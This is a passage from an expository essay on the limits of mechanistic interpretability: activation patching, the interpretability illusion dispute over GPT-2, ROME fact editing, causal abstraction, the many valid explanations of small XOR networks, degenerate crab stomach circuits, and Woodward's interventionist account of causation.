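recovery score = (p_patched − p_target) ÷ (p_source − p_target)

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it had the full effect of switching prompts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses a variant called causal tracing. Both runs have the same prompt, but in the target run the researchers add random noise to the activations that represent the subject's name. In one example, the probability of "Seattle" as the location of the Space Needle is 0.923 normally and 0.001 with the noise. If copying a state from the normal run raised it to 0.462, the recovery score would be 0.461 ÷ 0.922, or 0.5.

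*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats patching and ablation as the same kind of experiment. In both, the researcher sets an intermediate variable to a value other than its natural one and measures the change in output.

A patch made close to the output can easily score high. Copying the last layer's entire state will always make a model give the source's answer, just as writing 63 into the circuit that drives a calculator's display will always make the display show 63. Neither result shows anything about how the system arrives at its answers.

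### Stimulating neurons

A weak electric current in the motor cortex can make a limb move. Light can also make neurons fire if they carry a suitable light-sensitive protein. Both methods can show that activity in a particular place can drive a behaviour, but not that it normally does. For example, stimulating the monkeys' parietal area LIP could shift their choices even if they can choose almost as well while LIP is silent.

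Stimulation can also create a pattern of activity that the brain may never produce by itself. A current makes many neurons near the electrode fire together, along with passing fibres. Light can activate just one type of cell, but it often still makes those cells fire in unison. Patching can have a similar problem. The copied numbers come from a normal run of the network, but the rest of the target run stays as it was, and the combination may be one that no input would produce.

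### A complete flip through a silent unit

Suppose a network receives an input x, which is either +1 or −1. It has three hidden units and one output:

h = (x, 0, x)
y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x. The first unit, h₁, copies the input but has no effect on the output, like unit B in the earlier example. The second unit, h₂, is always 0, although changing it would strongly affect the output. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

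Networks often seem to store a property as a pattern across many units, so researchers patch along a direction in the activations instead of replacing whole units. For a direction v of length 1, the patch changes the target's activations only as far as the two runs differ along v:

h_patched = h_target + [(h_source − h_target) · v] v

Take x = +1 as the source and x = −1 as the target, and let v be (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ by (2, 0, 2), which amounts to √2 along v, so the patch adds √2 times v, or (1, 1, 0):

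h_patched = (−1, 0, −1) + (1, 1, 0) = (0, 1, −1)
y = 2 × 1 − 1 = +1

The output has flipped completely, with a recovery score of 1, yet h₃ is still −1. The patch took the difference between the inputs from h₁, which does not affect the output, and added part of it to h₂, which is normally inactive. Patching either of those units alone would not have changed the output. No input to this network produces the state (0, 1, −1).

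Removing the same direction doesn't expose the problem. Subtracting h's component along v turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output becomes 0 for both inputs. A researcher who ran both tests would conclude that the direction is sufficient and necessary. But setting h₁ and h₂ to zero leaves the output unchanged.

Searching for the most effective direction makes the problem worse. Patching h₃ alone changes the output from −1 to +1, while patching along (1, 2, 2)/3, which mixes all three units, changes it to +3. A search for the largest change would therefore pass over h₃, the unit that actually carries the input's value to the output.

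### Dormant pathways in GPT-2

The three-unit network comes from Makelov and colleagues, who call directions like h₁ "causally disconnected" and directions like h₂ "dormant". They looked for the same combination in the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete the sentence about Ann and Tom. Earlier researchers had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to attend to the other name.

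The MLP of layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads. (An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each position in the text separately.) It holds 3,072 numbers at each position, which a matrix then reduces to 768. Changes along at least 2,304 of its dimensions therefore never reach the output, as with h₁. The earlier research had found that this MLP contributes almost nothing to the task.

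Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it has a desired effect, to find a direction in the MLP. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average. The test sentences used names and wordings that weren't in the training set, so the direction wasn't just fitted to particular sentences. When they removed the part of the direction in the unread dimensions, the reduction fell to 13.5%. When they copied the entire state of the MLP, the preference for the correct name rose by 8%.

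If copying everything in a layer moves the model slightly the wrong way, the layer probably doesn't carry the signal. The comparison worked because the natural route bypasses the MLP. In the three-unit network, patching the whole layer would include h₃ and flip the output, so it would not reveal the problem with the direction.

Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction there with an even stronger effect. A random layer has learned nothing about names, but it receives information about the sentence and its output can affect later heads, which seems to be enough for such a patch to work.

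Patching along a more credible direction, in the model's running sum after layer 8, reduced the preference for the correct name by 140.7%, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong one. Removing the part of the direction that the main name-copying heads don't read still left a reduction of 127.5%. The heads in layers 7 and 8 write to this direction, and it closely resembles the one the name-copying heads are most sensitive to (a similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions). Patching can therefore find a route that the network really uses, but the evidence for this one comes as much from the heads that write to and read the direction as from the patch.

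### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues describe the MLP result as an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and make several objections.

The MLP patch hardly worked. It made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the running sum, and Wu and colleagues regard 4% as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch can reduce the model's preference by a large percentage without changing its behaviour. If a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has halved, but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that accounts for half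 of the preference matters, and three like it would change the answer. Their argument is reasonable, but the MLP result is still a partial effect, unlike the complete flip in the three-unit network.

Makelov and colleagues did change answers outright in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. For instance, they found directions in its MLPs that made it answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and the effect disappeared when they removed the unread part. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it may only return the source's answer and probably wouldn't work for other facts. They are right that this is a poor way to look for a mechanism. It also means that an outright change of answer is, by itself, weak evidence of having found one.

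Their most interesting objection is to the test for illusions itself, which splits a direction into a part that affects the output and a part that doesn't. In the three-unit network, the output depends only on the component along (0, 2, 1). The direction of h₃, which everyone agrees is the real route, splits into (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't. Patching with the first part alone keeps only 20% of the effect, so by this test h₃ is an illusion. For the misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, the same procedure keeps 40%, so the test rates it above the real one.

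The calculation depends on leaving the shortened part at its own length. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do in practice, to strengthen the objection. Rescaling instead removes the counterexample, because the rescaled patch has the full effect. But this is true for both directions, so the test still doesn't distinguish them. The test was informative in GPT-2, where the later layers read hundreds of dimensions, but it can't serve as a general definition of an illusion.

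There is also a deeper objection about what counts as a part. Define a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₁ − h₂. The output of the three-unit network can then be written as:

y = a − b + h₃

On any normal input, a, b and h₃ all equal x, so the network computes x − x + x. The patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes a from −1 to +1 and leaves b and h₃ unchanged. In these terms, the patch overwrites one of three copies of the input. All three affect the output, though two normally cancel. The algebra gives no reason to treat h₁ and h₂ as more real than a and b. Wu and colleagues therefore see such findings as facts about how networks represent things, and would welcome solid examples as evidence of hidden causal structure.

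Makelov and colleagues accept this for their small network but not for GPT-2, where an equivalent redescription would have to mix the activations of different components, such as an MLP and the running sum. They also find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains a pair of signals that cancel exactly. If parts have to be things that the network's architecture keeps separate, their argument is stronger. On either description, though, the patch changes the output by breaking a pattern that holds on every normal input. Wu and colleagues claim only that a perfect score means a proposed algorithm faithfully describes the network under the interventions performed, which is a weaker claim than that it explains how the network normally works.

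The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 small, patches to the running sum after layer 8 succeeded about 70% of the time, compared with 4% for patches to the MLP. Patching each attention head in that layer separately had a 0% success rate, even for the two heads that earlier research had identified as important, and patching those two together succeeded less than 20% of the time. A failed patch is therefore poor evidence that a part is unused, since several parts may each carry a share of the signal, and self-repair in later layers can also hide an effect.

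### Where tracing finds a fact and where editing works

ROME, a 2022 method for overwriting facts in a model, was built on the assumption that a fact should be edited where the model stores it. Its developers used causal tracing to choose which MLP to change. Hase and colleagues tested the assumption on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using 652 facts that it could reproduce. For each fact, they measured the recovery score at several layers and how well ROME could install a false alternative at the same layers.

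The correlation between recovery score and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME edits are usually made, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the recovery score raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and its successor usually edit, but editing within that range still worked for them.

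These correlations were unlikely to be large. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so little variation was left for the recovery score to predict. Tracing was also imprecise, because each patch restored five neighbouring layers at once. But the high success rates are a problem for the original assumption, because they mean that edits work even where tracing finds little sign of the fact.

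Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task to resemble tracing, so that the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite noise in the subject's name. Recovery scores did relate to the success of these edits, though the choice of layer still predicted it far better. Part of the original mismatch therefore arose because tracing finds states that can restore a true answer, while an ordinary edit needs a place where new weights can override one.

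The dormant pathways suggest why overriding is so easy. A ROME edit changes the matrix W at the end of an MLP by adding a simple term:

W′ = W + abᵀ

Here a and b are lists of numbers, unrelated to the a and b above. When the MLP holds activations x, the edit adds (b · x)a to its output. The edit works if b responds to the subject and a pushes later layers towards the new answer. Neither condition requires the old fact to be stored in that MLP, and b can pick up the subject from dimensions that W maps to zero. Makelov and colleagues built interventions on activations that closely imitated ROME edits. When they removed the part that lay in dimensions W maps to zero, success fell below 0.001 on a scale where 1 is complete success. They did not test the edits themselves, but the result makes it likely that many edits work by adding a new route and leaving the old one in place.

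An edit like that might well fail when a question reaches the fact by another path. Makelov and colleagues cite studies in which changing one fact often failed to change others that follow from it, and Joshi and colleagues cite a study in which edits reverted when the prompt was paraphrased.

All of these experiments used models from 2019 to 2021, so their percentages are no guide to current models, but the general point is less dated. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) survey 138 studies and use an example almost identical to the three-unit network to explain why a successful edit need not reveal the natural mechanism. For strong evidence of a mechanism, they ask researchers to also test alternative pathways.

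In one 2026 study from their survey, researchers took about 255 cases per model in which distracting documents had led to a wrong answer, and adjusted the model's features until it answered correctly. The procedure required knowing the correct answer in advance. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the model can be repaired under those conditions, but not that the adjusted features are the ones that normally produce correct answers.

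### An average effect, without necessity or uniqueness

Joshi and colleagues state exactly what a successful patch establishes. Let S be the patched components, h̃ the inserted state, x a prompt and y the output. The experiment shows that:

average over x of p(y | do(h_S := h̃), x) ≠ average over x of p(y | x)

The inequality is not evidence that the behaviour depends on S or that nothing else could produce it. Researchers often suggest both by calling S "the mechanism" of the behaviour when they report such a result.

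The average can also conceal a lot. If a patch made a model refuse 30 requests that it would have answered and answer 30 that it would have refused, the average refusal rate wouldn't change at all. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a study that strengthened a supposed sentiment circuit in the model Gemma-2-2B under four wordings of the prompt. With one wording, the score for classifying sentiment rose from 45.3 to 82.5, and with another it rose only from 86.4 to 89.4. The average gain over all four was about 15 points, which describes one of them well and the rest badly. (Some of the difference may simply be that a score of 86 leaves less room for improvement.)

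Necessity fails whenever there is a backup, as in the network where either of two units could switch on the output. Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a claim about a particular input x₀, for which removing S would have changed the output:

y(x₀ | do(h_S := 0)) ≠ y(x₀)

They recommend both inserting and removing states as a practical step towards closing the gap. Doing both does not close it completely, because the misleading direction in the three-unit network passed both tests.

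Researchers who claim that a patch's target is unique need to say which alternatives they are considering. In the three-unit network, h₃ is the only single unit whose patch flips the output, but patches along infinitely many other directions also flip it. A patch along (v₁, v₂, v₃) flips the output exactly whenever (v₁ + v₃)(2v₂ + v₃) = 1, and a curve of directions satisfies this equation. Patching could therefore support the claim that h₃ is "the unit that carries the signal" here, but it can't identify "the direction that carries the signal" without some further reason to prefer one direction.

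### Assumptions that papers rarely list

To infer a mechanism from a patch's effect, researchers need assumptions that the patching experiment doesn't test. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three for activation patching: the patched components account for all the causal pathways, the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel pathway, and the output measure captures the behaviour in question. They argue that any paper making a causal claim should state such assumptions, test at least one and explain how its conclusions would change if they failed.

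Lin and Liu audited 30 papers on model internals, and none had a section on these assumptions. By their stricter rule, 19 of the papers treated a measure of success, such as the effect of an ablation, as if it were enough to answer the causal question. By a looser rule, 26 did. Papers on activation patching did better than most. Only 2 of those 7 papers did this by the stricter rule, which Lin and Liu attribute partly to the literature on illusions.

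The audit is weaker evidence than "none of 30" suggests. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, not at random, so the figures can't show how common the omission is in the field. The coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would seldom reveal whether the main text contained such a section. They agreed on whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions for only 57% of papers. In a smaller audit, a single coder searched the main texts of ten papers and again found no dedicated section, but six discussed the assumptions in part.

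A missing section also doesn't mean that nobody tested the assumptions. The study by Makelov and colleagues, one of the ten papers, has no such section, although dormant pathways are its main subject.

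## Different mechanisms that pass the same tests

Even if researchers test every assumption behind a successful patch, another account of the mechanism might predict the same result. A test excludes only the accounts that predict a different result. Correct products up to 12 × 12, for instance, can't rule out either the table machine or the adding machine.

Similarly, the indirect effect in the symptom trial was not identifiable, because the data fitted both 0 and −2. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation of a neural network identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity.

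### Making the same swap in an algorithm and a network

The strictest standard in common use comes from the theory of causal abstraction. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if researchers can match its variables to parts of the network so that a change to any variable has the same effect as the matching change in the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, develop the theory and describe the usual test, the interchange intervention. Researchers run both the algorithm and the network on one input (the base) and on another (the source). In the algorithm they copy one variable's value from the source run into the base run, and in the network they copy the matching activations. Then they compare the two outputs. Over many such swaps, this gives the interchange intervention accuracy:

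IIA = (swaps in which network and algorithm give the same output) ÷ (swaps tried)

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small logical task. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the right answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm uses two intermediate variables. Y₁ records whether the first pair matches, Y₂ records whether the second does, and the answer is True if Y₁ and Y₂ are the same.

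| Run | First pair | Second pair | Y₁ | Y₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | pentagon, pentagon | triangle, square | True | False | False |
| Source | square, pentagon | triangle, triangle | False | True | False |
| Base with Y₂ from the source | pentagon, pentagon | triangle, square | True | True | True |

The algorithm predicts that the swap will produce True, although both ordinary runs produce False. This makes the test more demanding than many patching tests, because copying the network's whole last layer would only reproduce the source run's answer, False.

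Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that it follows this algorithm, with four units standing for Y₁ and four for Y₂. When they copy the four units for Y₂ from the source run, the network answers True. The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 pairs of base and source for each variable, and they report that the network agrees with the algorithm on every pair.

An interchange intervention can also distinguish between accounts that predict the same answer on every ordinary input. A critic might claim that the four units for Y₁ hold the first shape itself, not whether the pair matches. We can test this with the same base and a source whose first pair is two squares. If the units record whether the pair matches, they hold True in both runs, so copying them from the source into the base leaves the answer at False. If they hold the first shape, copying them turns "pentagon,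 pentagon" into "square, pentagon", so neither pair matches and the answer becomes True.

### Counting every account of one network

To find out how many explanations pass such tests, Méloux and colleagues chose a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, a function of two inputs that returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. They searched it in the two orders that researchers use on larger networks.

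In the first search, they looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They listed every subset of units and connections that links the inputs to the output, tested each one with the rest of the network deleted, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. In each of these circuits, they used a threshold to convert every unit's activations to 0 or 1, then looked for a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that would produce the unit's values from those of the units feeding into it. On average, 535.8 complete sets of gates fitted each circuit, which makes 45,543 interpretations in all.

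In the second search, they started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and tried to match the intermediate steps to groups of units in every possible way. They found 159 alignments with an IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm. (They had already excluded alignments that were merely narrower versions of others.)

These totals include many accounts that hardly differ, and many that a swap would rule out. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network of the same size. In half of them, one first-layer unit signals "not both inputs are on" and a second signals "neither input is on". In the other half, the roles are reversed. Both readings fit because each unit's activation falls as more inputs come on, so what the unit signals depends on where the threshold is set. In the first unit, a threshold of −0.003 separates two active inputs from one or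 none, and a threshold of 0.321 separates no active inputs from one or two.

A swap can tell these interpretations apart. Suppose we copy the first unit's value from a source with only one input on into a base with both on, where XOR is 0. If that unit signals "not both", it changes from false to true while "neither" stays false, so the output should become 1. If it signals "neither", it is false in both runs, so the output should stay at 0. The circuit-first search never made such swaps because it required only that the gates fit the activations on ordinary inputs.

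The algorithm-first search did make these swaps. In this second network it tested 56 formulas for XOR, and only four aligned perfectly, in a total of 12 ways. In all 12, the second unit signals whether both inputs are on, which agrees with half of the 24 interpretations and contradicts the rest. The four formulas are also very similar. All of them work out "both" and "at least one" and then combine the two. Two of them differ only in whether they state an intermediate step positively or negatively, and the other two add a redundant check. The main question the swaps left open was which of two units stood for "at least one", since either could.

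The raw counts therefore overstate the number of seriously different accounts, but even the stricter test rarely left only one. Méloux and colleagues repeated both searches on networks with hidden layers of two to five units. The median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. The circuit-first figures are lower bounds, because the search skipped circuits that kept more than 70% of the network. Choosing the simplest account didn't reduce the options to one either.

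Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute between one and six logical functions of the same two inputs. The number of mechanisms that passed the same tests fell significantly as the number of functions rose from one to four, then showed no clear further change. They had expected a fall because a network with more to do has less spare capacity. Large language models do vastly more tasks than these networks but are also vastly bigger, and the experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

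Wrong accounts of toy networks are also unusually hard to rule out, because there are so few ways to test them. Two binary inputs allow only 16 pairings of base and source, whereas a language task allows an enormous number, and a wrong account could fail on any of them. Méloux and colleagues also tried a larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its final layers. But those layers were again only three units wide, and the search didn't test algorithms. They reasonably argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should demonstrate why, but their own results don't show that it persists.

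### Alignment maps that can fit any algorithm

These searches matched each variable to whole units. If a network spreads a variable over many units, researchers need an alignment map, φ, which converts a layer's activations into an equally long list of new numbers and assigns one block of the list to the variable. They convert both runs, copy the block from the source to the base, convert the result back and let the network continue:

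h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the variable's block taken from φ(h_source))

In distributed alignment search, the method behind the disputed GPT-2 directions, φ is linear and amounts to a rotation. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if φ can be any reversible function, then under a few conditions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Each layer must preserve enough information to recover the input exactly, and for each possible output, it must have a state that leads to that output. The network must also have enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

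The calculator shows how a flexible map can fit the wrong algorithm. Suppose someone claims that the table machine multiplies by repeated addition and keeps its running total in the keypad circuit, which holds only the two typed numbers. If so, changing the running total from 21 to 28 during 7 × 8 should raise the answer to 63. A flexible enough map can convert "running total 28 instead of 21" into the typed numbers 7 and 9. The machine then looks up 7 × 9 and returns 63, as the claim predicts, even though the repeated addition is only in the map.

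A proof that such maps exist doesn't show that researchers would find them in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. They used the task with two pairs of shapes, but replaced the shapes with numbers. Linear maps gave a much lower IIA in the network's third layer than in earlier layers, which seems to show where the two intermediate answers can be found. With flexible nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated a location. The most flexible map reached an IIA above 80% even in an untrained network with random weights.

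They also tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Ann and Tom. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible map, IIA was perfect in untrained models of every size. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the algorithm still aligned with them after training, though less well than before.

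These maps had partly memorised the names. They worked on new sentences with the same names, but their IIA was low on new names. Researchers should therefore test maps on inputs that differ substantially from the training examples. Passing such a test still doesn't show that a map has found the route the model normally uses, because the misleading direction in GPT-2's layer 8 MLP also worked on new names.

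Restricting maps to linear ones removes the guarantee that any algorithm will fit. It also gave more sensible results in the 410-million-parameter model, where IIA rose as the model learned the task and was close to perfect only at the end of training. But the restriction assumes that the network encodes the variable linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found nonlinear encodings. If a linear search fails, either the network doesn't follow the algorithm or it stores the variable in a form that a linear map can't isolate. A successful search is also inconclusive, because the map may have learned some of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues suspect this happened because linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. They are inclined to favour linear encoding here but say they can't justify this formally.

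### The distance to the nearest false account

An experiment can establish a claim about a mechanism only if the data would look different if the claim were false. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference using the mechanism that would be hardest to distinguish from the real one, among all those for which the claim is false. The information distance, D*, is the average evidence per trial against that mechanism when the experimenter divides the trials between the available interventions in the best way.

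If an experimenter accepts a probability α of asserting a false claim, then a procedure that is sure to assert the true one needs, on average:

number of trials ≥ log(1/α) ÷ D*

With α at 0.05 and D* at 0.01, this comes to about 300 trials. If D* is 0, some mechanism that contradicts the claim would produce the same data, so no number of trials is enough. The experimenter then needs a different kind of observation, as with the two calculators.

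He and colleagues construct a similar pair of noisy networks. One has units that feed back into each other and the other is a simple chain, but both have the same relation between input and output at a given delay. Trials that record only this relation can never distinguish them. Recording one internal unit gives expected odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

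Next, He and colleagues studied thirty trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. The networks had learned to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, and all of them reached 100% accuracy. For each network, the researchers swapped the states of every possible set of its six hidden units. They defined the circuit size as the smallest number of units whose swapped states produced the predicted answer more than 90% of the time. The circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in the remaining network.

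Networks that behave identically can therefore carry the answer in different numbers of units. But some of these differences may be small, because the circuit size jumps whenever a set crosses the 90% threshold. Between two stages of training in one network, the best set of three units crossed it and the circuit size dropped from four to three, though accuracy was 100% at both stages.

He and colleagues also tested claims of the form "at most k attention heads suffice" in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. The models did the two-name task, recalled countries' capitals, and answered multiple-choice questions. Before each test, the researchers recorded the claim, the sets of heads they would try, and the number of trials they expected to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, and in 89% of these the number of trials fell within the range they had predicted. This method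 is much more careful than the common practice of estimating a circuit's success on a batch of prompts and reporting the estimate. In their GPT-2 models, the common practice with 100 prompts led to false claims 38% of the time when the best set of heads fell half a percentage point short of the threshold.

A certified claim of this kind identifies a location in the model, not an algorithm. In the test for capitals, He and colleagues took the outputs of a few heads from a run about a different country and copied them into the last position of the prompt. The model then gave that country's capital as the more likely answer. Those heads might look up the capital, or they might pass on an answer that earlier layers had already found. The claim would be certified either way. Similarly, swapping the last value in a calculator's memory chip would change the answer in both the table machine and the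 adding machine.

The claim "at most two heads suffice" doesn't rule out other pairs that would also suffice. He and colleagues can sometimes rule them out by testing every pair. In each of five versions of GPT-2 small that differed only in their random starting weights, exactly one pair worked. So we can identify a location, at a given threshold and for a given set of prompts, even when we can't identify the algorithm.

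### One rhythm from many circuits

Biologists have studied the same problem in a small circuit that controls part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. Its nerve cells fire in a regular sequence called the pyloric rhythm. A pacemaker group fires first and inhibits two other types of cell, which then fire in turn. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder reported that a simulated version of this circuit produced nearly the same rhythm under many different settings, including different connection strengths and numbers of ion channels (pores that let charged particles into and out of a cell). *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes two such simulated circuits that fire in the same pattern despite having quite different channels and connections. It adds that recordings from real animals show the same rhythm despite structural differences.

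Biologists use the term degeneracy when different structures do the same job. *Variability of Neuronal Responses* distinguishes it from redundancy, in which several identical parts do it. Degenerate structures can differ greatly. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports a set of model circuits in which the cells started and stopped firing in the same order in every circuit, yet seven of the 15 parameters each varied over more than 94% of the allowed range.

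*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that there are so many solutions because the circuit has many more parameters than its rhythm has features. Suppose the rhythm is normal whenever two connection strengths, x and y, multiply to 12. Then 2 and 6 work, as do 6 and 2, and infinitely many other pairs. Recording the rhythm more precisely wouldn't reveal which pair an animal has. Averaging the connection strengths across animals could even give a wrong answer, because the first two pairs average to 4 and 4, which multiply to 16.

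Disturbing the circuit can reveal differences that don't show in its normal rhythm. According to *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, extreme temperatures make the pyloric rhythm break down in different ways in different animals, although it looked much the same in all of them beforehand. Brief injections of current are more precise, because they shift the timing of the rhythm by amounts that depend on the strengths of particular connections. In He and colleagues' terms, these disturbances increase the distance between mechanisms that are indistinguishable in normal recordings.

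The pyloric circuits and the thirty recurrent networks show that behaviour doesn't determine the mechanism, since many systems share one behaviour. Each animal still has only one set of connection strengths, which someone could in principle measure. The XOR network raises a different problem, because Méloux and colleagues already knew every weight in it and still found many algorithms that fitted.

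### Rival accounts and compatible descriptions

Different accounts of a system can be compatible. "It multiplies by repeated addition" and "its transistors switch in this sequence" can both be true of one calculator, because they describe it at different levels. Likewise, "the pacemaker inhibits two types of cell, which then fire in turn" may be true of every crab in a tank, even if connection strengths differ between crabs. Méloux and colleagues exclude such cases by counting two explanations as incompatible only if they address the same behaviour in the same kind of terms and disagree about the algorithm or its location.

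We can recognise rival accounts by finding an observation or intervention for which they predict different results. The table and repeated addition are rivals because they predict different answers for 13 × 4 and different numbers inside the machine during 7 × 8. Two formulas for XOR that differ only in calling a unit's state "both" or "not both" predict the same result for every possible swap, so they are one account in two notations. Cases are harder to classify when the alternative description mixes separate parts, as in the dispute over whether GPT-2's dormant pathway is one of several cancelling signals.

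Whether two accounts count as the same also depends on how much detail they are meant to include. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two accounts as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first and two count. They made 100 networks for each procedure and used the networks' activations to measure how hard it was to tell two procedures apart, on a scale from 0 (always distinguishable) to 1 (never). The sorting procedures averaged 0.43 when compared with one another, but only 0.01 when compared with counting. A researcher can treat the four sorting procedures as one answer when asking whether a network sorts or counts, but not when asking whether it sorts in ascending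 or descending order.

### Accounts that predict and control equally well

One reasonable reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatist view that several accounts are acceptable if each lets people predict and control the system. They interpret part of Wu and colleagues' defence of distributed alignment search as pragmatist. If two accounts of the XOR network both predict what every swap will do, an engineer can use either.

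The reply works when the accounts agree on everything the user will use them for. But researchers usually know only that the accounts agree on the tests they have run, and the accounts may diverge on others. Sutter and colleagues' maps predicted and controlled the models' answers very well until the maps were tested on new names. Before that test, a pragmatist would have had as much reason to accept those maps as to accept a correct account.

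The right intervention can also depend on which account is correct. If either of two units in an XOR network can represent "at least one input is on", changing one may be enough to steer the output, but removing that signal completely may require disabling both.

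## Whether the gap is one of kind or of degree

An engineer who can't tell which of two units carries a signal may only need more experiments. Or perhaps no number of experiments would be enough, because an explanation of a mechanism consists of something that experiments of this sort don't show. Philosophers disagree about this, and it is easier to see where they disagree if we write out the case for a gap as an argument:

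1. An account of how something works states the steps that lead from cause to effect.
2. The result of an intervention states how an outcome depends on a part, under the changes tried.
3. Systems with different steps can agree on all of those dependencies.
4. So the results of interventions do not establish the steps.

### Testing the premises

Nearly everyone accepts that an account of how something works states steps, but people mean different things by a step. Some mean one thing bringing about another, as when a molecule opens a receptor, which seems to be more than a fact about what would change if something else did. Others mean only a dependence between neighbouring variables. A single intervention can establish such a dependence, for example overwriting the adding machine's running total with 28 and getting 63.

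The premise about interventions is hard to deny because it only describes what an experimenter records. But the recorded outcome doesn't have to be the system's final output. A researcher can change one intermediate value and measure the effect on the next, and enough of these results come close to a list of steps.

Most of the disagreement is about what "all of those dependencies" covers. If it covers only the changes someone has tried, the premise is clearly true, and the XOR network, with its thousands of fitting interpretations, is an extreme case. The conclusion is then fairly modest, since an untried change might still settle the matter. It also applies to every science, because data never rule out every conceivable alternative. The argument is stronger here than in most of chemistry because an engineer could build either calculator, so the alternatives aren't far-fetched.

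If the premise covers every possible change to every variable, it implies that two systems could differ in their steps even though no experiment would reveal it, which would make the gap one of kind. The two calculators don't support this stronger claim, because they respond differently to some interventions.

### Woodward's interventionism

The philosopher James Woodward is the best-known defender of the view that causal knowledge is knowledge of what would happen under interventions. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, quote the definitions from his book *Making Things Happen* (2003). Relative to a set of variables V, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while all the other variables in V stay fixed. To count as an intervention on X with respect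 to Y, a change must:

- cause X to take some value
- override X's other causes
- affect Y, if at all, only by way of X
- be statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts by another route.

Whether a cause is direct therefore depends on what is in V. If V contains only the typed numbers and the answer, the typed numbers are direct causes of the answer in both calculators. If an investigator adds the adding machine's last running total to V and holds it at 56, changing the typed numbers no longer changes the answer, so they act only through the total. Adding earlier totals in the same way gradually reveals the algorithm. The table machine has no such totals to add. On this view, the gap between knowing that the chip matters and knowing the whole algorithm is one of degree.

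Woodward's slogan, as Baumgartner and Gebharter report it, is that there is no causal difference without a difference in what people could manipulate. If so, any two systems with different causal steps must respond differently to some possible intervention. But the slogan follows from his definition of causation, so anyone who thinks that causing is something other than making a difference won't accept it. An intervention can also count as possible even if nobody knows how to carry it out. The result of the symptom trial would have been clear if someone had changed the blood marker without using the treatment, but for many real markers there is no known way to do that.

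### Production and organisation

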